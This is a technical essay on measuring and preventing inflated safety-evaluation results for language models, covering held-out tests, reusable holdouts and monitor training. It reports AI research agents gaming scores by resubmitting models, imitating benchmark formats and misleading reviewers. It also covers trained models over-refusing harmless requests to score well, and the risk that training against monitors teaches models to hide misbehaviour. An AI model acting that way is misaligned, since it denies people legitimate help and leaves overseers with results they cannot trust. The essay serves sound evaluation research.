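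For all ten failures, the method with the highest optimised score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for final testing still helped when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the audits, they made the model safer for almost every failure and conversation length. Optimising against a set of tests can therefore produce real improvement, at least in small models.

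The size of the improvement on the optimised benchmarks is less certain. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases its score upwards. The formula given earlier gives a bias of about 2.6 standard errors if all 150 methods were equally good, but the bias is probably smaller in practice. It can't explain the audit results, because the audits were separate measurements.

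A monitor that read the records afterwards found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those runs. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some runs in more than one group. Only resubmission ever helped, and just one such run reached the top three for its failure. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so we can't infer much from the low rate about agents that do.

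Instruction-following scores also fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The models still passed the check for lost capability because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### Why one benchmark was not enough

The transfer seems to have depended on optimising several benchmarks. The same researchers had one team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it widened the gap by 11.9%, leaving the model worse than before training.

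Three more teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks it had not been optimised for, the average change was at most 0.03 in either direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Refusing more requests was an easy way to score well on a single benchmark. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, although the check required at least 58%.

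Even with several benchmarks, models with higher optimised scores were not always safer. The researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two failures. Lower ratings indicate safer models.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
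| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from moving from the bottom to the middle of the ranking. Above that, agents kept raising the optimised score, but the audit results hardly improved. One method near the bottom slightly improved its deception benchmark scores but made the model more deceptive in the audit. The evidence is limited because it covers only four methods for each of two failures, and Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations for the plateau. The small models may already have been about as safe as they could become, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect.

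A further experiment on sycophancy shows how the optimised score can rank two methods wrongly. The researchers repeated the search but allowed only methods that a judge considered sufficiently novel. The new winner scored higher than the original winner on the optimised benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. The same restriction worked well for power seeking, where the novel method was far safer in the audit.

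A generated trait evaluation has one generator, one rubric and one judge, so it is much closer to the single benchmark than to the varied set. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if it differed from the others testing the same failure in subject, data source, scorer or type of interaction. Adding a handwritten set, a multi-turn test and a scorer with a separately written rubric would bring a trait evaluation closer to that standard, though nobody has shown how many differences are enough.

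### Optimising the audit itself

In later experiments, Chen and colleagues used the audit as the training target. For a week, agents tried to improve models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters on ten safety dimensions at once, using ratings from Petri. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the audit, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

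These results are weaker evidence of transfer than those from the main experiments because the audit was both the target and the reported measure. A new audit with a different judge would be needed to find out how much of the 65% reflected safer behaviour in general.

The researchers added checks for some of the ways a model could score well with the judge. They rejected versions that became incoherent, or that refused more harmless requests or mentioned being tested more often than the starting model did. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model had a safety score of 48 but refused too many harmless requests. Without the refusal check, the team would have selected it over the best permitted version, which scored 22. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections.

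A model rewarded for a low sycophancy score may learn to disagree needlessly as a shortcut. A team can check for this by including true claims and good plans in its tests and seeing whether the model still endorses them.

### What withholding a measure costs

Keeping the best test out of training can leave the model with a trait that training on the test could have removed. Suppose ordinary training removes sycophancy in half of all runs, and training against the test raises this to 80%. If the chances of a low score are the same as in the first example, the results would be as follows.

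| | Test kept out of training | Test used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the trait | 50% | 80% |
| Models with a low score | 50% | 90% |
| Low-scoring models without the trait | 90% | 84% |

Training on the test is better for a developer who can do only one run, because 80% of models trained that way lack the trait. Keeping the test separate is better if the developer can discard models that fail and train again. Getting a low score then takes two runs on average, and a model that gets one has a 90% chance of lacking the trait. This holds only if the runs are independent. If the developer changes the training after each failure to get a better result, the test gradually becomes a training target.

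*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, considers the cost of retraining, among other factors. A proxy here is any measurable stand-in for alignment, and the post notes that ordinary training objectives already contain many. It argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back from it. For sycophancy, a developer might train on a broad set of cheap generated questions and hold back a smaller set of realistic conversations with human ratings.

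Weak tests are a harder case. MacDermott considers the objection that aligned models may be rare and tests for misalignment poor. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the probability that a model is aligned to only about 2%. Such a test is hardly worth protecting from training, but its weakness is no reason to train on it, because a test that barely distinguishes good models from bad ones is also a poor guide for training.

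*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) makes a more practical argument for training on proxies. Current models behave well in some important ways, and developers achieved this by training on imperfect measures of good behaviour. GPT-5 may be an example, since OpenAI rewarded low sycophancy scores and sycophancy also fell in live use. A rule against ever training on a trait measure would have prohibited that reward.

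### The dispute over model internals

Researchers disagree most sharply about measurements of a model's internal activations, such as trait vectors and probes. Some want to use these in training, while others want to reserve them for checking the trained model.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs, and never on the techniques they use to find out how it produced them. He argues that training on those techniques would teach the model to disguise its thinking, and developers would lose the ability to see misbehaviour when they most needed it.

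Benson (2026) applied this warning to Goodfire, a company that had published its case for using interpretability in training, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*. Developers can also break the rule by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that unintended training pressure on properties meant to be held out can make evaluations badly misleading. Its examples include training on a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) and on scenarios that resemble honeypots.

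In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) thinks that a general taboo on training with model internals would be a mistake. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, that developers already accept this for a model's outputs, and that experiments should settle whether internals are different. He adds that internals might capture things that behaviour cannot, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was being watched. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

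Nanda defends only some uses of model internals. He worries more about training against a probe that is repeatedly retrained as the model changes than about training against a fixed one. Repeated retraining could produce a model that no probe can read, while developers who use a fixed probe can probably build a new one afterwards. He is more optimistic when a model could learn a task in several ways and the intervention only has to make it less likely to learn the unwanted one. Preventative steering is one technique he has in mind.

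Commenters replied that keeping a detector out of training matters most. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. A developer who trains directly on activations and no longer sees a problem may have taught the model to hide it, and has nothing deeper left to check. One commenter also expected companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide problems. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many methods, some of which may keep working after others fail.

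A narrower rule would largely satisfy both sides. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) argues that developers may train on any proxy as long as they reserve others that are uncorrelated with it. The post credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the best statement of this limit, which also rules out training on anything similar to the reserved measure. Two measures can be correlated because they miss the same misbehaviour or because optimising one makes both less reliable. Training against monitors has produced evasion in some experimental settings and real improvement in others, so a simple yes or no can't replace the rule.

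A second test can be much less valuable if its errors are correlated with those of the first. In the earlier example, a model's low score on a test used in training left the developer 58% confident that the trait was gone. Suppose the model then passes a reserved test, which models without the trait pass 90% of the time. If models with the trait pass it only 10% of the time, even after the training, the developer's confidence rises to 92%. If they pass 60% of the time because the tests share blind spots, it rises only to 67%.

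A trait vector and a trait score from the same pipeline are likely to share blind spots, so training on one and testing with the other only weakly separates training from evaluation.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* offers a worked example of using internals as a target. Its method subtracts a measurement of the unwanted trait, $s$, from the ordinary reward $r$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

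The aim is to stop the model from learning a trait just because it is common in preferred answers. In the team's experiment with deliberately taught traits, this adjustment substantially reduced the share of answers that a judge rated as showing them. The judge read the model's answers, not its activations, so the result is better evidence than a fall in $s$ would have been. However, as with the team's token filtering, the judge was not fully independent.

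## What to hold out, and how often it can be used

A held-out measure is more useful the less it shares with the training measure. The table lists five levels of separation from weakest to strongest, and each row adds a change to those in the rows above it.

| What the team changes | Inflation it can detect | What it still misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the same prompt | Fit to particular questions, and luck in picking the best setting | Fit to the generator, trait description, rubric, judge or format | A little computing time |
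| Items from another generator and another trait description | Fit to the situations one model tends to invent, or to the sides of the trait one description mentions | Errors in the rubric and judge | Someone must write the description and check that it covers the same trait |
| Another rubric and judge | Credit for features that the old scoring confused with the trait | Blind spots common to both judges, and behaviour outside short questions | Little for rescoring old answers, more for checking the new rubric against people |
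| Another format, such as long conversations or tool use | Suppression that holds only in short answers | Behaviour that appears only with real users | Many model calls per item, and a simulated user or tools |
| Human ratings or real use | Errors common to all the judges, and situations no generator produced | Rare or cue-dependent behaviour, and flattery that raters enjoy | Raters' time, users' privacy and often a wait until release |

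A team can skip a row, but it will miss errors of that kind. For example, a team that scores ten-turn conversations with the old rubric will still count coldness as candour.

Some of the best evidence on how much these changes matter comes from *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source tool that generates a whole evaluation from a description of a behaviour. The tool interprets the description, writes scenarios, simulates the user and any tools, and has a judge score each conversation from 1 to 10. Each step can use a different model. When the team changed only the model that wrote 100 questions about politics, the slant of the questions changed. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model.

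The model that plays the user can matter even more. The team used system prompts to give models known quirks, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on, and checked whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. With GPT-5 playing the user, the peppy and ordinary models scored about 1 point apart, compared with about 6 when other models played the user. A test that weak would make almost any intervention look successful, so a new format needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the trait that should score high.

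To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation with their labels was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two best judges. The team labelled the transcripts only after settling the judge's instructions, which is the right order. However, it had refined those instructions based on these two models' mistakes, so another judge might do better with instructions tailored to it.

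Rescoring old answers takes little effort, and researchers could do it more often. Ye and colleagues rescored all their steering results with a second judge and found the same main pattern.

Some tests can approximate real use before a release. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so the artificial setting had probably not distorted that result much. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its audits from real, public coding sessions. It also describes LURE, a method that replays a real session and adds a single request relevant to alignment. A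 team could test for sycophancy the same way, by replaying a long code review and having the user defend a bug at the end.

### Why a random split is weak

The easiest way to get a test set is to generate one batch of items, shuffle it and set half aside, but if the batch contains near-duplicates, both halves will contain versions of the same question.

Bloom's diversity setting shows how easily this happens. At a setting of 0.2, the model writes ten base scenarios and produces variants of each until there are 50. Suppose a team splits those 50 at random into 25 tuning items and 25 test items. The chance that all five versions of a scenario land on the same side is

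$$2 \times \frac{25 \times 24 \times 23 \times 22 \times 21}{50 \times 49 \times 48 \times 47 \times 46} \approx 0.05$$

On average, then, nine or ten of the ten scenarios appear in both halves. A steering strength that happens to suit those scenarios will do well on the test even if it doesn't work on new ones.

Even without such variants, items generated from one prompt tend to follow a template. In a sycophancy set, many might have a user announce an achievement, mention how hard they worked and ask for an opinion. A search for duplicate text will miss these similarities because the wording changes with the topic, such as a novel in one item and a bakery in the next.

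A better method is to split by theme:

1. Label each item with the user's role, the subject and what the user hopes to hear. Whoever does the labelling should not know how any model scored.
2. Put items with similar labels or a similar structure into one group. In doubtful cases, merge the groups, because a group that is too large only makes the sets less balanced, while one that is too small lets near-duplicates cross.
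3. Assign whole groups at random to tuning, validation or testing.
4. If several prompts or generators produced the items, treat everything from one prompt as a single group and keep at least one prompt entirely for testing.

Splitting by prompt is stricter than splitting by theme, since the same template can appear in every theme. It also needs more material. Forty questions on eight themes, divided into four sets, leave only two themes per set, and a result from two themes is weak evidence about the others.

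Nghiem and colleagues split their fine-tuning data this way when they built their misalignment monitor. They calibrated it on four whole datasets and tested it on three others. They also left out each calibration dataset in turn and recomputed the main direction of change. Its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.98 every time, so no single dataset had determined it. They chose the threshold for calling a checkpoint dangerous using only calibration data, and included harmless maths training as a control. A trait evaluation could use the same check by leaving out one theme at a time. If sycophancy falls by 40 points with every theme included but by only 15 without the business plans, the team has mainly suppressed flattery about business plans.

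### Why 200 answers are not 200 observations

Studies with persona vectors commonly score 200 answers, ten to each of twenty questions. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so ten of them carry less information than one answer to each of ten questions. For $m$ questions with $K$ answers each, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

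Here $\rho$ is the correlation between scores for two answers to the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers are equivalent to $200/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 36, independent answers. The table shows the equivalent number for other ways of collecting answers at the same correlation.

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
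| 50 | 4 | 200 | 80 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Collecting more answers to the same twenty questions can never make them worth more than 40 independent answers. The only way past that limit is to write more questions, which a language model can do in minutes.

Ignoring the correlation makes results look more certain than they are. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 27 points, treating 200 answers as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 points, when the correct margin is about 9.

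The value of 0.5 is only an example. At 0.1 the same 200 answers would count as about 105, and at 0.9 as only 22. A pilot run can estimate the value for a particular instrument. Gupta and colleagues repeated each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scenarios with very high or very low average scores varied little between repeats, while those with mid-range averages could give different results each time. Repeats are therefore most useful for questions with mid-range average scores.

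To compare two models, a team can ask both the same questions, average each model's scores on each question, and calculate one drop in score per question. With twenty questions, the data are then twenty drops, and the team doesn't need to estimate any correlation. If some questions are variants of one scenario, the team should average over each scenario first, so 50 questions built from ten scenarios give ten drops.

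Large audits need the same care. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an audit that ran 181 scenario instructions with two auditor models and had three judges score every conversation, giving 1,086 scores for each model tested. If the six scores for each instruction had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, all 1,086 would estimate the model's average score only about as precisely as 310 independent scores.

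### How a test wears out

Even a carefully separated test set loses value as a team uses it. How fast depends on whether the team chose its comparisons in advance.

The correction is simple if a team fixes the list of models it will score before seeing any results. Under a standard bound that holds for any scores between 0 and 100, keeping the scores of 20 models all within 10 points of their true values with 95% confidence takes about 330 independent items. For 2,000 models it takes about 560, so a hundred times as many comparisons requires less than twice as many items.

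Choices that depend on earlier scores are harder to correct for. For example, a team might see that a steering strength of 1.5 did well, try 1.6, notice that layer 16 beats layer 15, and combine the two. Each new model it tests then depends on the random errors in the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data.

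The analyst used the held-out set only to confirm each attribute, which feels like good practice. A team working on sycophancy could do the same by testing 50 small changes to its training data and combining those that lower the held-out trait score.

The more a team learns from each result, the more room it has to overfit. Suppose it makes 20 comparisons and follows a fixed rule that chooses the next model to test using only the results so far. We can then count every model it could reach and correct for that number. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting argument in one of their proofs.

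| What the team learns after each comparison | Models it could reach | Independent items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 20 | About 330 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the second fail | 210 | About 450 |
| Pass or fail, with no early stop | About a million | About 880 |
| The trait score to one decimal place | About $10^{57}$ | About 6,700 |

These are worst-case figures. If item scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, roughly a sixth as many items would be enough, and few teams use every decimal place of a score to tune their models. Comparing the rows is still useful, because it shows that a team that needs to check its work twenty times can do so quite safely if it sees only whether each model passed.

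### The reusable holdout

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) opened the formal study of this problem, and Dwork and colleagues turned the theory into a procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to one set, which for a trait evaluation would be the tuning items. A program guards the held-out set and answers each question in three steps:

1. It compares the average on the tuning items with the average on the held-out items.
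2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it reports the tuning average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out average plus noise and takes one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 5 points. A team measures a 40-point fall in sycophancy on its tuning items, and the fall on the held-out items is 37. The gap is below the threshold, so the program reports 40. After more tuning, the team measures a fall of 48, but the held-out fall is still 37. The program now reports 37 plus a little noise, and the budget shrinks. The noise hides the influence of any single item, which makes it hard to fit the held-out set even on purpose.

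In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. In another, where 20 attributes predicted the label, it still let the analyst find a good classifier.

Trait evaluations, however, have too few items for the guarantee to apply. For 20 questions, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the main theorem's guarantee needs about 1.1 million independent held-out items. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own simulations. With a few hundred items, Thresholdout is still a sensible practice, but it has no proven guarantee.

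It also assumes that the items are independent draws from one source, but items that share a scenario are not independent. More importantly, Thresholdout can't detect errors that the tuning and held-out items share. In the earlier worked example, it could have caught at most 6 of the 32 points of inflation.

*SparseValidate*, from the same paper, answers any yes-or-no question about the held-out set and stops after a fixed number of failures. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also releases only yes or no, and suits a scientist who explores one dataset freely and confirms the findings on another before publishing. It is probably the more practical choice for most trait evaluations, because a person outside the team can run it without special software.

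### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions in which hundreds of teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its method reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

Suppose lower trait scores are better, the margin is 5 points, and the best score so far is 30. The third column shows what the team sees.

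| Attempt | Score on the held-out items | Score reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 30 |
| 2 | 24 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 25 |
| 4 | 19 | 20 |

The team can't tell whether attempt 3 was slightly better or much worse than attempt 2, so it can't chase small random differences. Reported scores are multiples of the margin, so a score starting at 100 can improve at most twenty times, however many models the team submits. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows very slowly with the number of submissions $k$, at most in proportion to $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$ for $n$ items. With an ordinary leaderboard that reports nearly exact scores, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

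Blum and Hardt demonstrated the difference between an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder with an attack that submits random answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. On 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard showed a large improvement, although the combined answer was no better than guessing on other data. The Ladder's scores differed only slightly from the true accuracy.

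Reusing a test set can do much less harm in practice. When Blum and Hardt reran a photo-rating competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest that analysts who only check whether a new attempt clearly beats the last one already act much as the Ladder would require. But the competition had 3,600 public test items, and scores on a set of twenty questions depend far more on luck.

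Choosing the margin is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. A new model must beat the old one by at least one standard error of the item-by-item difference. If those differences have a standard deviation of 20 points over 100 independent items, the margin is 2 points. They call this test a heuristic, since it doesn't correct for repeated use.

The Ladder tracks only the best score, so it doesn't show how much worse the other models were. It also can't measure inflation, which requires scores for the untreated model too. It weakens when several people share a test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five teams that use one sycophancy set and compare notes would need about five times as many items as one team would.

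### Fresh items for every run

Bloom avoids much of this loss of validity by writing new scenarios each time, which prevents a model from memorising the questions in training and a team from tuning to chance results in one batch. Anthropic says it wants faster ways to generate evaluations because fixed tests can end up in training data and improving models can make them obsolete.

However, a model can still fit the generator when the batches are new, as in the earlier example of a model that had learned only to criticise business plans. Most of the instrument also usually stays the same between batches. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a version of Bloom that runs on Petri, generates both the scenarios and the judge's scoring scale from one description of the behaviour. A gap in that description therefore affects both the questions and the scoring in every batch.

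Changing the source of the questions helps more than drawing new ones from the same source. A team might tune on questions from three generators and test on a fourth, with a new description each time. Meridian Labs' Petri Bloom makes part of this easy because users can choose the auditor, target and judge models separately.

Fresh batches also add noise to comparisons. If the treated model happens to get gentler scenarios than the control, the difference looks like suppression, so both models should face the same new scenarios. Even then, the conversations diverge because Bloom's simulated user adapts to what the model says. Teams that need an exact comparison can use single-turn prompts, which Bloom can keep identical. A good way to show this noise is to report how much results vary between separately generated suites, as Gupta and colleagues did for their own benchmarks, using three suites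 of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues recommend always citing a Bloom score with its seed, the configuration file that holds the behaviour description, examples and model choices. This makes a result reproducible, but a published seed also lets a developer generate unlimited practice material. The researchers warn that models may become better at recognising Bloom's evaluations if these enter future training data.

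Petri's auditor improvises each conversation, but from a shared library of instructions. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes over 170 of them. Because anyone can read these instructions, private ones are safer for a final test, and a developer who claims a good Petri result should state whether training used the public ones or material modelled on them.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. Petri's third version separates the auditor from the target and integrates Bloom. An add-on called Dish runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the real software around it. These changes make it easier to replace one part of Petri at a time, but they don't establish how often a team may use the result. Companies can also still tune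 their models against Petri because it is public, even though it is independent of them.

Updates to a tool can change scores too. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic revised the instructions by hand and added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. On Claude models, remarks about being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. Some models also showed less unprompted initiative, but a likely reason was that opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and the models missed them. Anthropic therefore advises reading Petri scores mainly as comparisons between models. A developer who tests the control on an old version and the treated model on a new one could mistake the effect of the update for suppression.

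### A protocol for one trait

Suppose a team wants to use preventative steering to reduce sycophancy in a model. The protocol below combines the measures above. No study has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are starting points.

The team needs four sets of items and an evaluator who does not work on the intervention.

| Set | Source | Purpose | Who sees it | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The team's generator, description and rubric | Extracting the vector, filtering data or computing a reward | Everyone | Unlimited |
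| Tuning | Other themes from the same generator | Choosing the layer, strength and checkpoint | Everyone | Unlimited, but counted |
| Validation | A second generator and description, with a new judge | Deciding whether a candidate is ready | The evaluator, who tells the team only pass or fail | Up to ten, stopping at the second fail |
| Sealed test | A third generator and description, a separate rubric and judge, several formats, and human ratings for a sample | The reported result | The evaluator, until the results are final | Once |

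Before training, the evaluator writes a description of sycophancy without reading the team's, then asks a colleague to confirm that both describe the same trait. Otherwise, a test of a narrower trait could be mistaken for a harder test of the same trait. Bloom's "delusional sycophancy", for example, involves users with fantastical or psychotic beliefs, and a method could fail on that but succeed on ordinary flattery.

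The evaluator then writes the validation items and most of the sealed items, finalizes the rubrics, and tries them on two models, one told to flatter and the other to be candid. If the scores barely differ, the instrument is too weak. The evaluator may drop items that never draw out sycophancy, but then needs to collect new answers for the baseline. Items chosen for their high scores scored high partly by chance, so reusing the same answers would exaggerate the later drop in scores.

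One hundred separate scenarios is a reasonable size for the sealed test. If the fall varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average fall has a margin of error of about 4 points. The inflation is the difference between this average and the average fall on the tuning scenarios. With 100 tuning scenarios, its margin of error is about 5.5 points. With only 20 scenarios in each set, it would be over 12 points.

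During training, the team also trains two controls on the same data as the treated model, one without the vector and one with a random vector of the same size. It uses at least three random seeds for each model and logs every setting it scores. The sealed items stay on a system that the training code can't reach. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to enforce this separation for their automated researchers, and froze each method's write-up before anyone saw its results.

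After training, the team freezes the models, writes down which comparison it will report, and gives the evaluator a list of the system prompts, templates and subjects in the training data. For every sealed item, the evaluator then prepares versions that add likely cues, such as the training system prompt, a template from the data or another name for the assistant. A version with a harmless prompt of similar length shows whether any added text has the same effect.

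Because a cue can change the control's behaviour too, the evaluator subtracts that change. Let $T$ be the treated model's score and $C$ the control's:

$$\text{cue effect} = (T_{\text{cue}} - T_{\text{plain}}) - (C_{\text{cue}} - C_{\text{plain}})$$

Suppose the treated model scores 15 for sycophancy on plain items and 45 with the training template, while the control scores 60 and 65. The template raises the treated model's score by 30 points and the control's by 5, so it brings back 25 points of sycophancy beyond its usual effect. The evaluator counts all versions of an item as one scenario when calculating the margin of error.

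After training, the evaluator can also write a smaller set of items aimed at shortcuts the training may have taught. These should include true claims and good plans, to catch needless disagreement. The evaluator should report their results in a separate column, because someone who has studied the training data can make the test unusually hard, and the items written before training give a fairer average.

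Every model answers the sealed test once, in random order, and the judge does not know which model wrote which answer. Two people rate a sample of the answers under the same conditions. If each person rates 200 answers at three minutes per answer, the rating takes about 20 hours in total.

**When to retire a set.** A sealed set becomes a validation set as soon as its result influences a further change to the model, even if nobody on the team has read an item. This includes a failed test that sends the team back to work, so the next attempt needs a new sealed set. A set should leave service altogether if

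- its items, rubric or close copies of either have entered training data;
- it has used up its budget of checks;
- the treated model scores clearly better on it, relative to the control, than on a fresh set of the same kind;
- models often recognise its items as tests;
- the control scores so low that there is little left to suppress.

A team may keep running retired sets to look for failures, but should not report a pass as new evidence.

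### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to work out what the intervention could have fitted. A report of trait suppression should give:

- the trait description, generator, rubric, judge and format for each set, and which of these the sets had in common;
- how the team split the items, with the number of separate scenarios as well as the number of answers;
- how many settings, checkpoints and training runs the team scored on each set, and what it learned from each check;
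- when each set was written relative to training, and who had access to it;
- scores for the treated model and every control on both the reused and the sealed instruments, with margins of error calculated over scenarios;
- results for each theme, format and cue, including those that got worse;
- agreement between the judge and human raters on the treated model's own answers, since a judge that was accurate before training may not be accurate afterwards;
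- the versions and settings of any automated tool.

Tool settings can change how models rank as well as their scores. Gupta and colleagues compared four Claude models for bias towards themselves, varying how much reasoning the evaluating model used. Agreement between the resulting rankings was only 0.38, where 1 means the order never changed. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased at every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably.
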